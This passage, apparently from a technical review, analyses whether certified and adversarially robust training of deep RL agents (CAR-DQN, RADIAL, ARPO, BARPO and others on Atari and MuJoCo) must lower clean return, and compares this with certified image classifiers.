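| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.2 / 33.4 | 1341.8 / 1341.8 | 44,495 / 44,445 |
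| CAR-DQN (bounds) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1356.0 / 1356.5 | 49,500 / 48,230 |

With bounds, CAR-DQN's clean return is 1.8% below the baseline on Freeway, 2.9% above it on BankHeist and 19.3% above it on RoadRunner. The RoadRunner gain is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from chance variation between episodes. However, the gain depends heavily on the baseline. Sun, Gao and Weng measured a return of 48,320 for a standard DQN on the same game, and CAR-DQN's return is only 2.4% higher.

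As in the RADIAL paper, the comparison lacks a standard agent with as much training as the robust ones. The ablation experiments include an agent trained on the ordinary average error, but it is probably the released standard agent with no extra training. Its BankHeist score of 1325.5, with a standard error of 5.7, is identical to the figure that Oikarinen and colleagues published for that agent.

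The two PGD-trained agents allow a fairer comparison of the losses, because the CAR-DQN group used SA-DQN's settings for both. On RoadRunner, replacing SA-DQN's loss with CAR-DQN's raised clean return by 49% and more than doubled return under attack. On Freeway, the same change raised return under attack from 23.4 to 33.7 but hardly changed clean return.

The returns in the table are averages over 50 episodes. The paper also plots training curves over five seeds, in which CAR-DQN improves steadily while SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN lose clean return on BankHeist and RADIAL-DQN loses it on RoadRunner. Training took about 14 hours for CAR-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN, 20 for WocaR-DQN and 27 for SA-DQN. The main comparison used only two attacks, PGD and MinBest, both of which try to make the preferred action less likely. A stronger attack such as PA-AD might have lowered the returns further.

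The theorem covers a policy's behavior but not whether a verifier can certify the network that computes it. The PGD version of CAR-DQN has a certification rate of zero on Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, while the version with bounds has rates between 0.947 and 0.985 across the four games. On Freeway, the version with bounds scores 0.7 points less than the PGD version, with standard errors of 0.1 or less. If that gap is real, making the network certifiable lowers clean return by about 2%, a loss the theorem doesn't cover.

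### Which part of the loss does the work

The paper tests its theory by comparing training on the average error, the root mean square error and the CAR-DQN loss. Only the CAR-DQN loss produces robust agents. But it differs from the other two in more than how it measures error. They use only accurate frames, while CAR-DQN also searches the perturbation box. A second experiment separates these two differences by varying λ. Table cells again give clean and attacked returns.

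| Training loss | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, accurate frames | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1325.5 / 27.0 | 43,795 / 0 |
| Root mean square, accurate frames | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1314.5 / 18.5 | 30,620 / 0 |
| Average of worst errors in each box (λ = ∞) | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1326.0 / 1316.0 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| Weighted toward large errors (λ = 1) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1356.0 / 1356.5 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
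| Largest error in the batch only (λ = 0) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1307.5 / 1288.5 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

Most of the robustness comes from the search inside the box. The agent in the third row averages over states, as DQN does, and still keeps 90% or more of its return under attack on every game. This fits the example with narrow slots, where every box extending 0.01 on either side of a state contains a slot. The worst error in each box is therefore 100, and averaging these errors over states gives the same value as taking their maximum.

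Setting λ = 0 gives the loss closest to the theory, but on RoadRunner the agent trained with it has a clean return 39% below the standard agent's. The CAR-DQN paper attributes this to wasted data, since only one step from each batch of 32 trains the network. The default, λ = 1, is a mild compromise that gives a step with a worst error of 0.7 1.8 times the weight of a step with a worst error of 0.1. On RoadRunner, any λ from 0.5 to 10 gave similar results.

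(The second row contains another Freeway agent that scores about 21.7 with or without an attack, like the two that may have learned to hold the joystick up. It had no certified actions and no robust training at all.)

These results are good evidence for the loss but weaker evidence for the theorem. The CAR-DQN group point out that the clean and attacked curves nearly coincide during training, and take this to confirm the consistency assumption, but the curves would also coincide for an agent that ignores the screen. The claim that robustness need not reduce clean return depends on the returns coinciding at a high level. On Pong, the theorem isn't needed to explain this, because SA-DQN already had the maximum score with every action certified.

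If an agent beats a standard DQN on the harder games while withstanding attacks, then robustness doesn't require a lower clean return than that DQN's. It could still require a lower return than the best possible play, which may score far higher on RoadRunner. One could test the assumption directly by solving a small game exactly and counting how often the optimal action at a state the agent visits differs from the optimal action at some observation in the box around that state.

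### CAR-PPO and continuous actions

The 2025 paper extends the argument to algorithms that train a policy directly. It considers a divergence between action distributions in each state, rather than errors in Q-values. It argues that conventional policy-gradient methods control the average of this divergence over states, and that robustness requires controlling its maximum. CAR-PPO therefore updates the policy with the gradient of a surrogate for that maximum. The paper tests CAR-PPO on MuJoCo and claims that it performs better than earlier methods there.

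The CAR-DQN theory covers environments with a finite set of actions, but the MuJoCo robots have continuous ones. The consistency assumption is also much less plausible for these robots. The best torque for a joint generally changes a little with every change in posture, so two neighbouring postures almost never share exactly the same optimal action. Without that assumption, the theorem doesn't establish whether a robust policy must give up return.

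A robust policy could still give up almost no return, because return usually falls off slowly near the best action and a slightly wrong torque may reduce it very little. The reduction depends on the perturbation budget, and a budget of 0.15 or 0.2 of an input's typical variation isn't obviously small. A good result for CAR-PPO would show that its loss function trains well, but couldn't confirm an assumption that the task violates.

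Robust policies seem most likely to have to give up return on HalfCheetah, since SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO, WocaR-PPO and the smoothed S-PPO all scored below standard PPO there. But the lower scores could also come from training, because policy-gradient methods can settle in a local optimum even when a policy that is both high-return and robust exists.

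## Training against the strongest attacker: ARPO and BARPO

The CAR-DQN theory gives conditions under which the best clean policy is also the most robust one. If a robust agent scores lower under those conditions, training failed to find that policy. Li and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the CAR-DQN papers, looked for such failures by training PPO agents against the strongest attacker they could compute. Their methods give no certificates because they train with attacks instead of provable bounds. The results still matter for certified training because some bound-based losses have nearly the same worst-case objective.

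### The max-min objective

Standard PPO looks for the policy with the highest return on accurate observations. *Adversarially robust policy optimization* (ARPO) looks for the policy with the highest return against whichever attacker hurts that policy most:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

Here π∘ν is the policy π acting on the false observations that the attacker ν supplies. In the PPO version, the agent gathers experience on accurate observations. For each recorded step, a gradient search then finds the observation within the perturbation budget that most lowers the PPO objective, by making a good action less likely or a bad action more likely. PPO updates the policy as if the agent had seen that observation.

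The table again shows median agents and their lowest return across six attacks. On Humanoid there are only four, because Li and colleagues left out the two that train an attacker by reinforcement learning.

| Robot | Clean, PPO | Clean, ARPO | Clean-return cost | Attacked, PPO | Attacked, ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 31.8% | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 55.1% | 336 | 1270 |
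| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | 72.0% | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | 68.2% | −3107 | 1648 |
| Humanoid | 5227 | 551 | 89.5% | 910 | 522 |

(The paper prints 56% for Walker2d, but its returns give 55.1%.)

On the first four robots, ARPO lost between a third and three quarters of its clean return and became much more robust. On Humanoid it lost nearly all of its clean return and also scored lower under attack than standard PPO.

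Li and colleagues measure robustness as the share of clean return that an attack removes. ARPO loses less than 4% on Ant, which makes it almost perfectly robust by this measure. But weak agents can also look robust, since an agent that ignores its observations loses nothing. The ARPO agent on Hopper scored 3156 under one attack, 50% more than its clean return, so its policy is probably far from the best available.

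### A trap in a two-state example

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the shape of the objective. Gradient ascent stops at any stationary point, even one where the policy is far worse than the best one. The strongest attacker lowers the objective sharply for fragile policies but hardly at all for robust ones. If every gradual route to the best policy passes through fragile or low-scoring policies, training can stop at a robust but poor policy.

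They illustrate this with an environment that has two states and two actions. In state 1, action 1 earns −0.45 and moves the agent to state 2 with probability 0.3, while action 2 earns −0.1 and moves it there with probability 0.01. In state 2, both actions earn 0.5, but action 1 keeps the agent there with probability 0.8, while action 2 sends it back to state 1 with probability 0.99.

With γ = 0.9, the best policy takes action 1 in both states. It accepts a lower immediate reward to leave state 1 and then mostly stays in state 2. Because both states have the same best action, the consistency assumption holds even if the attacker can always show the agent either state. A robust policy therefore need not give up any return.

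The table gives discounted returns, averaged over the two starting states:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Clean | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.22 | −2.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2 | −2.09 | −2.09 |

Suppose training starts from a policy that always takes action 2. Standard training first learns to take action 1 in state 2, which raises the return from −0.65 to 0.22. Once the agent can stay in state 2, leaving state 1 is worthwhile, and the return rises to 1.03.

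ARPO can't take this route. An agent that takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2 scores −2.09 under attack, because the attacker swaps the two states and so turns the policy into the worst one in the table. To stay robust, the agent has to change its behaviour in both states together. If it takes action 1 with the same probability p in each state, its return with or without an attack is:

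| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | −0.65 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 1.03 |

These values are not in the paper but follow from its rewards and transition probabilities. The return falls until p reaches about 0.34, then rises. Gradient ascent therefore ends at always taking action 2 if it starts below 0.34, and at the best policy if it starts above. Li and colleagues find that about a third of all starting policies, counting those that behave differently in the two states, end at the poor policy.

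### How much of the account has a proof

The example proves that training against the strongest attacker can create a trap that standard training does not have, even when a policy can be robust without losing return. It does not show how common such traps are in larger tasks or whether the robots' training runs fell into one.

Li and colleagues also prove that, in the example's set of robust policies, the best policy connects to most of the others only through the policy with p ≈ 0.777, so removing that policy would split the set in two. They conclude that such narrow connections tend to isolate stationary points from each other. The example doesn't support this conclusion, because ascent from any p between 0.34 and 0.777 passes through the connecting policy and continues to the best one. Ascent gets trapped because of the dip in return around p = 0.34.

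A separate theorem for ARPO in general bounds the average squared size of the gradient over K training steps by the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and the other depends on how accurately the attack search finds the worst observation. With an accurate search, ARPO therefore approaches a stationary point, which may be good or bad. Standard training has the same kind of guarantee at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't imply that either method will get a higher return.

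The theorem also assumes that the sampled objective curves upward, like a bowl, as the observation changes, so that the attacker has a single worst observation that moves smoothly as the policy changes. This assumption is doubtful for the robots. If a policy's mean action varies linearly with the observation, the log-probability of any given action curves downward. The sampled objective multiplies this log-probability by the return that followed, which is usually positive on these tasks, so it curves downward too. Hopper also has 11 inputs but only 3 joints to control, so some changes to its observation may leave the mean action, and therefore the objective, unchanged.

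### BARPO: a less harmful attacker

Bilevel ARPO (BARPO) also trains the policy under attack, but its attacker picks the observation in each state that changes the action distribution most, as measured by KL divergence. This change may push the agent toward a worse action or a better one, so BARPO's objective is never lower than ARPO's, and its valleys between good policies should be shallower.

SA-PPO searches for the same observation but penalizes the size of the change. BARPO evaluates the PPO objective at that observation, so training favours policies that act well on it. The full version adds this term, weighted by κ, to the ordinary PPO objective. Training takes about twice as long as with standard PPO.

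A theorem supports the choice of attacker. If an attacker lowers the return by small gradient steps and the action distribution changes only slightly, the lost return is at least some multiple of the KL divergence. Such an attack therefore can't change the policy's actions much without lowering the return. But BARPO is a close substitute for ARPO only if the observation that changes the action distribution most is also nearly the most harmful one, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

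BARPO removes the trap in the two-state example. The largest change always comes from showing the agent the other state, so BARPO trains the agent exactly as standard PPO would if the two states had swapped labels. The best policy takes the same action in both states, so the swap doesn't affect the result, and training reaches that policy from any start.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes on the robots. Each cell gives the clean return and the lowest return under attack. "With PPO" means the training loss includes the ordinary PPO objective. Values marked ≈ are approximate because the paper gives those ARPO figures only as percentages.

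| Robot | Standard PPO | ARPO with PPO | BARPO alone | BARPO with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 3699 / 1130 | 3675 / 1037 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | ≈4200 / ≈2500 | 4287 / 3473 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 4997 / ≈1090 | 3619 / 3337 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | ≈5390 / 1185 | 3647 / 2659 | 5024 / 2825 |
| Humanoid | 5227 / 910 | 6035 / 5637 | 6177 / 5871 | 6615 / 6031 |

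The best evidence that ARPO's losses were avoidable is that BARPO alone had a higher attacked return on every robot (3337 against 1079 on HalfCheetah), even though ARPO maximizes attacked return. Policies with a better worst case than ARPO's therefore existed, at least against the attacks tested, and their clean return was also 75% to 156% higher on the first four robots. This argument doesn't need the consistency assumption, which is implausible for robots.

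The result doesn't show that ARPO got stuck. Its training may have been slow, because an attacker that ruins every action leaves the algorithm little to learn from. One test would be to continue training a good BARPO agent with ARPO. If the agent kept its return, that would suggest that ARPO can keep a good policy but has trouble reaching one.

Adding the ordinary PPO objective also recovered most of ARPO's clean return. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, ARPO with PPO scored slightly higher on clean observations than full BARPO. Li and colleagues argue that this version still has many poor stationary points. Its clean returns don't support this claim, although its lower returns under attack on all five robots show a weakness.

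A similar mixture would work in the two-state example if the strongest attacker's part of the objective had less than about 12% of the total weight, because always taking action 2 would then no longer be a stationary point.

### The cost that remains

Full BARPO's clean return was higher than standard PPO's by 19.6% on Hopper, 1.5% on Walker2d and 26.6% on Humanoid, and lower by 4.2% on HalfCheetah and 6.6% on Ant. SA-PPO showed a similar pattern. BARPO improved on earlier methods in robustness rather than clean return. Averaged over the four robots other than Humanoid, its clean return was 0.9% below SA-PPO's, and its lowest attacked return was 75% higher.

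The costs also depend on κ, which Li and colleagues chose from three values. Cells again give clean return and lowest attacked return:

| Robot | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.3 | κ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2151 / 959 | 3684 / 1340 | 3636 / 1083 |
| Walker2d | 4672 / 1615 | 4732 / 2699 | 4401 / 3254 |
| HalfCheetah | 5133 / 749 | 4837 / 3181 | 3843 / 3436 |
| Ant | 5596 / 439 | 5557 / 1413 | 5024 / 2825 |

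The main results use κ = 1.0 on Ant and 0.3 on the other three robots. At κ = 0.1, BARPO scored above standard PPO on both HalfCheetah and Ant. Larger values of κ lowered clean return and raised attacked return on both robots, so BARPO reduces the trade-off between clean and attacked return but does not remove it.

The gain in attacked return for each point of clean return lost varies a lot. On HalfCheetah, going from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered clean return by 296 points and raised attacked return by 2432. Going from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered clean return by 994 and raised attacked return by only 255.

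Hopper doesn't follow this pattern. Its clean return was lowest at the smallest weight, where training should be closest to standard PPO. Chance variation between training runs may explain this, even though the scores come from median agents.

### Does the account apply to bound-based losses?

RADIAL-PPO is the certified method closest to ARPO, but it computes the worst case from provable bounds instead of an attack search. These bounds are at least as pessimistic as any attack, so they should lower the objective at least as much for fragile policies, and more where the bounds are loose. If the account is right, RADIAL-PPO should be more likely than ARPO to get stuck when both give the ordinary objective the same share.

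Li and colleagues' results agree with this. RADIAL-PPO had a lower clean return than ARPO with PPO on all four robots they tested it on, by 5% on HalfCheetah and by about 40% on Walker2d. The methods also differ in the weight of the robust term and, on three of the robots, in training length, so the bounds may not be the only cause.

Traps might also help explain why RADIAL-PPO scored 2531 on Walker2d in this study but 5252 in its own paper. Li and colleagues trained it for 4 million steps, about as many as the RADIAL paper did, so short training can't be the reason. If some runs got stuck and others didn't, the scores of the 17 agents should fall into two clusters.

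The account applies less directly to SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, because DQN doesn't use gradient ascent on the return. But their penalties may also be small for a policy that ignores its observations and larger for the policies between it and a good one.

### Reward-preserving attacks

BARPO's attacker ignores the return. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the attacker according to how much return the agent can still achieve. Its example is a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide nearly everything from the agent, which still has time to recover. On the bridge, the same attack makes crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from repeated failure. A fixed perturbation budget is therefore too large in some states and too small in others.

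Their attacks must satisfy a condition at every state and action:

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ \ge\ Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr)$$

Each Q is the return of the best policy under one condition, either the chosen attack, the strongest allowed attack or no attack. The fraction α is set between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 with no attack and 20 against the strongest attacker, α = 0.5 means the chosen attack must leave a return of at least 60 achievable.

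The fraction α also sets how much clean return the agent should give up for safety. Apart from a correction term, the agent switches to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean return. For a 10-point loss in clean return, the worst-case gain must exceed 4.3 points at α = 0.3 and 40 points at α = 0.8.

When the strongest attack can make all actions yield the same return, the best clean policy stays optimal for any α above zero. The agent can then learn to recover from errors, but it gains nothing by choosing safer routes.

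Schott and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid with one goal and several cells that end the episode with a penalty. An agent that plans against the full set of attacks never reaches the goal, but one that plans with α = 0.3 does. These attacks change how the agent moves, so the example doesn't directly concern false observations.

In large tasks, the Q-values of the best policies are unknown, so the method trains a network to estimate the return at each attack strength and uses those estimates to choose a strength. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α preserved performance without attacks and made agents robust to a wide range of attack strengths, while fixed and randomly chosen strengths did worse. If the network overestimates the return, the method can choose an attack that is too strong.

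### Pruning during robust training

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) change the network rather than the attacker. They train PPO agents with SA-PPO's penalty and prune the network during training by setting some of its weights to zero. Their main theorem shows that the return lost to an attacker is at most the product of a constant, the perturbation size and a sensitivity bound. The sensitivity bound is itself a product of one number per layer, calculated from the size of that layer's weights. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any of these numbers, so pruning never loosens the guarantee.

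However, the title claims more than the theorem proves, because a layer can become more sensitive while its bound falls. For example, a layer with weights 1 and 1 in the first row and 1 and −1 in the second stretches an input change by at most 1.41 times, and its bound is 2. Setting the −1 to 0 lowers the bound to 1.73 but raises the maximum stretch to 1.62.

The guarantee also contains the large constant α from the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which makes it too loose to be very informative about a typical agent. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 for the actions and perturbations of length at most 0.075, the limit on lost return is about 1185 times the sensitivity bound. No attacker can reduce the return by more than 200 in this setting, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the sensitivity bound is below 0.17. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that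 the bound can be loose and offer a tighter one, but pruning can loosen that one.

A further theorem includes the loss from pruning itself. It limits the total shortfall under attack by the sum of three terms:

- the unpruned agent's shortfall on accurate observations
- the return that pruning may remove, which grows with the size of the deleted weights
- the return that an attacker may remove from the pruned agent

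Deleting small weights keeps the second term low. Heavy pruning increases it but shrinks the third term, so the theory predicts that moderate pruning works best.

On Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, Pedley and colleagues report that pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the baseline's clean return, and that clean return sometimes rose. A loss of up to 5% is about as large as BARPO's on HalfCheetah, so pruning may reduce sensitivity with little loss of clean return, but it isn't clear that it avoids a loss altogether. The 25% is the best case across tasks and pruning levels, and someone choosing a level in advance should expect less.

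## Is it the same trade-off as in image classifiers?

Certified training began with image classifiers, where it clearly lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. A classifier resembles an agent whose episodes last one step: it receives an image, chooses a label and earns a point if the label is right. Longer episodes change the problem because some choices can matter much more than others, and because an agent's choices determine what it sees next. Most Atari agents also trained at a smaller perturbation budget than is common for classifiers, which might explain part of any difference in the trade-off.

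### What certified training costs a classifier

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that a network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it labels correctly with a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the label. Most papers report both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet is harder, with 200 classes, and its usual budget is 1/255.

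*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares older methods with a new one, AD-CERT. AD-CERT first trains a "teacher" network on attacked images. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the teacher's label probabilities while its own images are under attack, and an interval-bound loss keeps its outputs provable. The table gives all figures as percentages, and attacked accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks.

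| Dataset and budget | Teacher, clean / attacked | AD-CERT, clean / certified | Interval bounds alone, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.49 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 26.77 / 19.82 |

The teachers have almost no certified accuracy. The verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten images and proved none of them robust.

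Comparing AD-CERT with its teachers understates the loss in clean accuracy because the teachers are already robust. The same seven-layer design reached 89.89% on CIFAR-10 when it copied a teacher on unperturbed images only, so it can do at least that well without a robustness term. AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 10.7 points below that figure at 2/255 and 36.2 points below it at 8/255. As percentages of the baseline, the form used for clean return, the losses are 12% and 40%. They would be greater if measured against larger ordinary networks, which exceed 95%.

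Poor tuning caused some of the losses in clean accuracy in earlier papers. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran 300 trials per method and benchmark to find the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, their tuned CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6% in clean accuracy over the best earlier result. At 8/255, methods from different years performed about equally well, with only marginal progress since the first interval-bound training.

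Kaulen and colleagues also criticize the common practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs were worse in every case. The interval-bound figures in the table come from a benchmark that tuned on the test images, so they are probably optimistic.

### Why classifiers lose accuracy

A network may rely on features that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that this can force a trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In a version of their example, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label. Averaging the weak features gives 99.9% accuracy, but an attacker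 who shifts each of them by 0.06 reverses all the means and reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Their theorem implies that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy here has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

Real images need not force this trade-off. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) measured how far apart CIFAR-10 images of different classes are. Even the closest pairs differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing both images by up to 8/255 per pixel could make them identical only if they differed by no more than 0.063 in every pixel. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images therefore exists, although training may not find it.

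*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2019, a different group from SA-DQN's) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and the *boundary error*, which is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that an attack within the budget can make it mislabel. The paper's training method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the difference between the network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version.

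The split is an identity, so it doesn't imply a trade-off by itself. The paper also gives an example in which the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε along a line. The best clean classifier makes no mistakes without an attack but misclassifies every input under attack. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the inputs in both cases. The ring of three states had the same pattern, with the best clean policy getting the full return without an attack and none under attack, and the coin-flipper getting half in both cases.

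Robust classification may also need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a simple model in which one labelled example is enough for accurate classification, but robust classification needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension. Lack of data can't explain all of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, because AD-CERT used the same training images as plain interval bounds and scored 11.7 points higher in clean accuracy and 9.1 points higher in certified accuracy at 2/255.

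That improvement fits the explanation that loose bounds regularize a network too strongly. The better recent methods no longer train on a guaranteed bound over the whole box. SABR, for example, finds an attacked input and propagates interval bounds only through a small box around it. In the toy network at ε = 0.2, the true worst-case lead of "go" over "wait" is 0.8, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4. Interval bounds over the full box give −0.2, while a box a quarter as wide, placed at that corner of the allowed region, gives 0.55. The training loss is then closer to the true worst-case loss, but it is no longer a guaranteed bound, so a separate verifier has to supply the proofs after training.

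Tighter guaranteed bounds have not worked as well for classifiers. Melis and colleagues cite research attributing this to discontinuities, which make the loss harder to minimize. They found that lowering the weight of the interval-bound loss on TinyImageNet raised clean accuracy and, up to a point, certified accuracy. Lowering it further made certified accuracy collapse. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, likewise conclude that carefully reducing regularization is crucial, especially at large budgets.

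### Larger training budgets on Atari

Most Atari agents were trained with a perturbation budget of 1/255, an eighth of the larger CIFAR-10 budget. The smaller budget can't explain the whole difference between agents and classifiers, because TinyImageNet classifiers also use 1/255. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT's clean accuracy was 14% below its teacher's, and the verifier could prove the label correct on only 28% of images. RADIAL-DQN lost at most 2.1% of clean return, and at least 89% of its steps were certified in every game. Certifying a step is easier than certifying a label, though, because the action doesn't have to be the right one.

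*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* reports RoadRunner returns for larger training perturbation budgets, both on clean frames and under PGD at the same budget as in training. Standard DQN scored 41,492 on clean frames and 0 under attack.

| Training budget | RADIAL-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 46,224 / 45,990 | 49,398 / 49,456 |
| 3/255 | 34,656 / 35,082 | 47,348 / 43,578 |
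| 5/255 | 35,160 / 34,826 | 42,545 / 39,235 |

RADIAL-DQN's clean return fell by 25% between 1/255 and 3/255 and then stayed level. CAR-DQN's return fell by 4% over the same range, which is within the noise, and by 5/255 it was 14% lower than at 1/255, a drop of about three standard errors. Between 1/255 and 5/255, RADIAL-DQN went from 11.4% above the standard agent to 15.3% below it, while CAR-DQN went from 19.1% above to 2.5% above. CAR-DQN at 5/255 would be 12% below the stronger standard DQN in the smoothing study.

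A larger perturbation budget in training lowers clean return on this game, as it lowers accuracy in classifiers. It also gives more protection, since the CAR-DQN agent trained at 1/255 scored only 15,592 under an attack of 5/255.

Wu and Vorobeychik raised the budget in steps of 1/255 and retried failed steps. The table compares two versions, one that trains on attacked frames and one that uses RADIAL's interval bounds. Each attacked score is the lowest from four attacks.

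| Game | Standard DQN, clean | Attack-based, clean | Bound-based, clean | Largest test budget | Attack-based, attacked | Bound-based, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 25/255 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 33.1 | 20/255 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| BankHeist | 1325.5 | 1285.5 | 1225.5 | 15/255 | 250.5 | 228.5 |

The bound-based agent lost 7.5% of clean return on BankHeist and 2.4% on Freeway. On BankHeist, it still scored 1223.5 under attack at 10/255, almost its full clean return. CIFAR-10 classifiers lose about 40% of their clean accuracy at the smaller budget of 8/255.

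On RoadRunner, a simpler bound-based version without retries scored 41,045, which is 5.4% below the standard agent. It scored 37,865 under an attack of 10/255. It lost much less than RADIAL-DQN trained directly at 5/255.

The classifier results at 8/255 are certified, whereas these returns were measured under attack. An attack can also fail against an agent that isn't robust. Wu and Vorobeychik found that the bound-based agents often had *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the network's output was so flat around an input that a gradient search had no direction to follow. They therefore added attacks that start from 1,000 random points. This makes the scores more credible, but a verifier could still fail to certify many of the actions.

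The retries and the longer training both favour the robust agents in this comparison. Each step of the sequence took 4.5 million frames, so an agent that went from 1/255 to 12/255 one step at a time needed about 50 million, compared with 6 million for standard DQN. The reported score is the median of three complete runs, but which run counts as the median also depends partly on clean return.

The smaller loss on Atari at large budgets probably has to do with the images. The games draw a few objects in flat colours, and a change of 10/255 rarely hides one. Cats and dogs in photographs differ in texture and shape, with no such simple cue. This is a conjecture that Wu and Vorobeychik's results don't test.

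### Which classifier explanations fit agents

The fragile features described by Tsipras and colleagues can hardly explain the losses on the robots, because their example needs many weak inputs. Hopper has 11 inputs, so at most ten could be weak features like those above, and averaging ten gives 54% accuracy. Even Humanoid's 376 inputs would give only 72%, well below the 95% of the single strong feature, so a network would have little reason to rely on the weak ones. Yet every robust PPO agent lost clean return on HalfCheetah, which has far fewer inputs than Humanoid, so something else lowers the return there.

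Atari frames have enough pixels for the effect. But CAR-DQN, trained against attacks at 1/255, scored 34.0 on Freeway and the standard agent scored 33.9, so the game doesn't require fragile features at that budget. Nobody has tested larger budgets directly. One could round each frame to, say, eight brightness levels, which removes most patterns fainter than the rounding step, and train a standard agent on the result. If its clean return stayed the same, that would show that the agent doesn't need the faint patterns.

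Some evidence goes against the idea that robust agents simply drop bad features. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes certified agents as learning non-robust features and inaccurate values, based on earlier experiments by its author, Korkmaz. Mao and colleagues found that certified training has the potential to improve classifiers' accuracy on images unlike those in training, but Korkmaz's certified Atari agents did worse than standard ones under many image changes. These results may not conflict, because they involve different networks and image changes.

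The split into ordinary and boundary error also applies to returns. An agent's shortfall under attack is its shortfall on accurate observations plus whatever the attacker takes away. Zhang and colleagues bound the second part by a constant times the largest change the attacker can cause in the action distribution. A classifier can be treated as a one-step agent with a discount factor γ of 0, which makes the constant twice the largest reward. At γ = 0.99, the constant is about 20,000 times the largest reward, because an error can happen at any of about 100 steps and can affect about 100 steps after it. In the worst case, the same small change in the action distribution could therefore do far more damage to an agent than to a classifier.

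A trade-off is unavoidable when stripes of nearby states need opposite actions. The consistency assumption rules out such stripes, as the distances between CIFAR-10 images do for classifiers. This seems reasonable for Atari at 1/255. But ruling them out guarantees little, since certified CIFAR-10 classifiers lose 40% of their accuracy even at a perturbation budget where the classes are well separated. A good policy may exist and still be hard to train or certify.

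Lack of data is a different problem in reinforcement learning than in image classification. Atari and MuJoCo agents can generate as much experience as their designers have compute for, and they play the same game in training and testing. ProcGen is closer to image classification, because the agent trains on a fixed set of levels. In an experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues, an agent trained with RADIAL-PPO on only 10 Fruitbot levels did poorly on new ones. That would be expected if robust training needs more data, but a single game is weak evidence.

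In other cases, the lower return may come from too little training, since Wu and Vorobeychik's agents lost less return after training much longer. No experiment so far has trained both a standard and a certified agent until they stopped improving.

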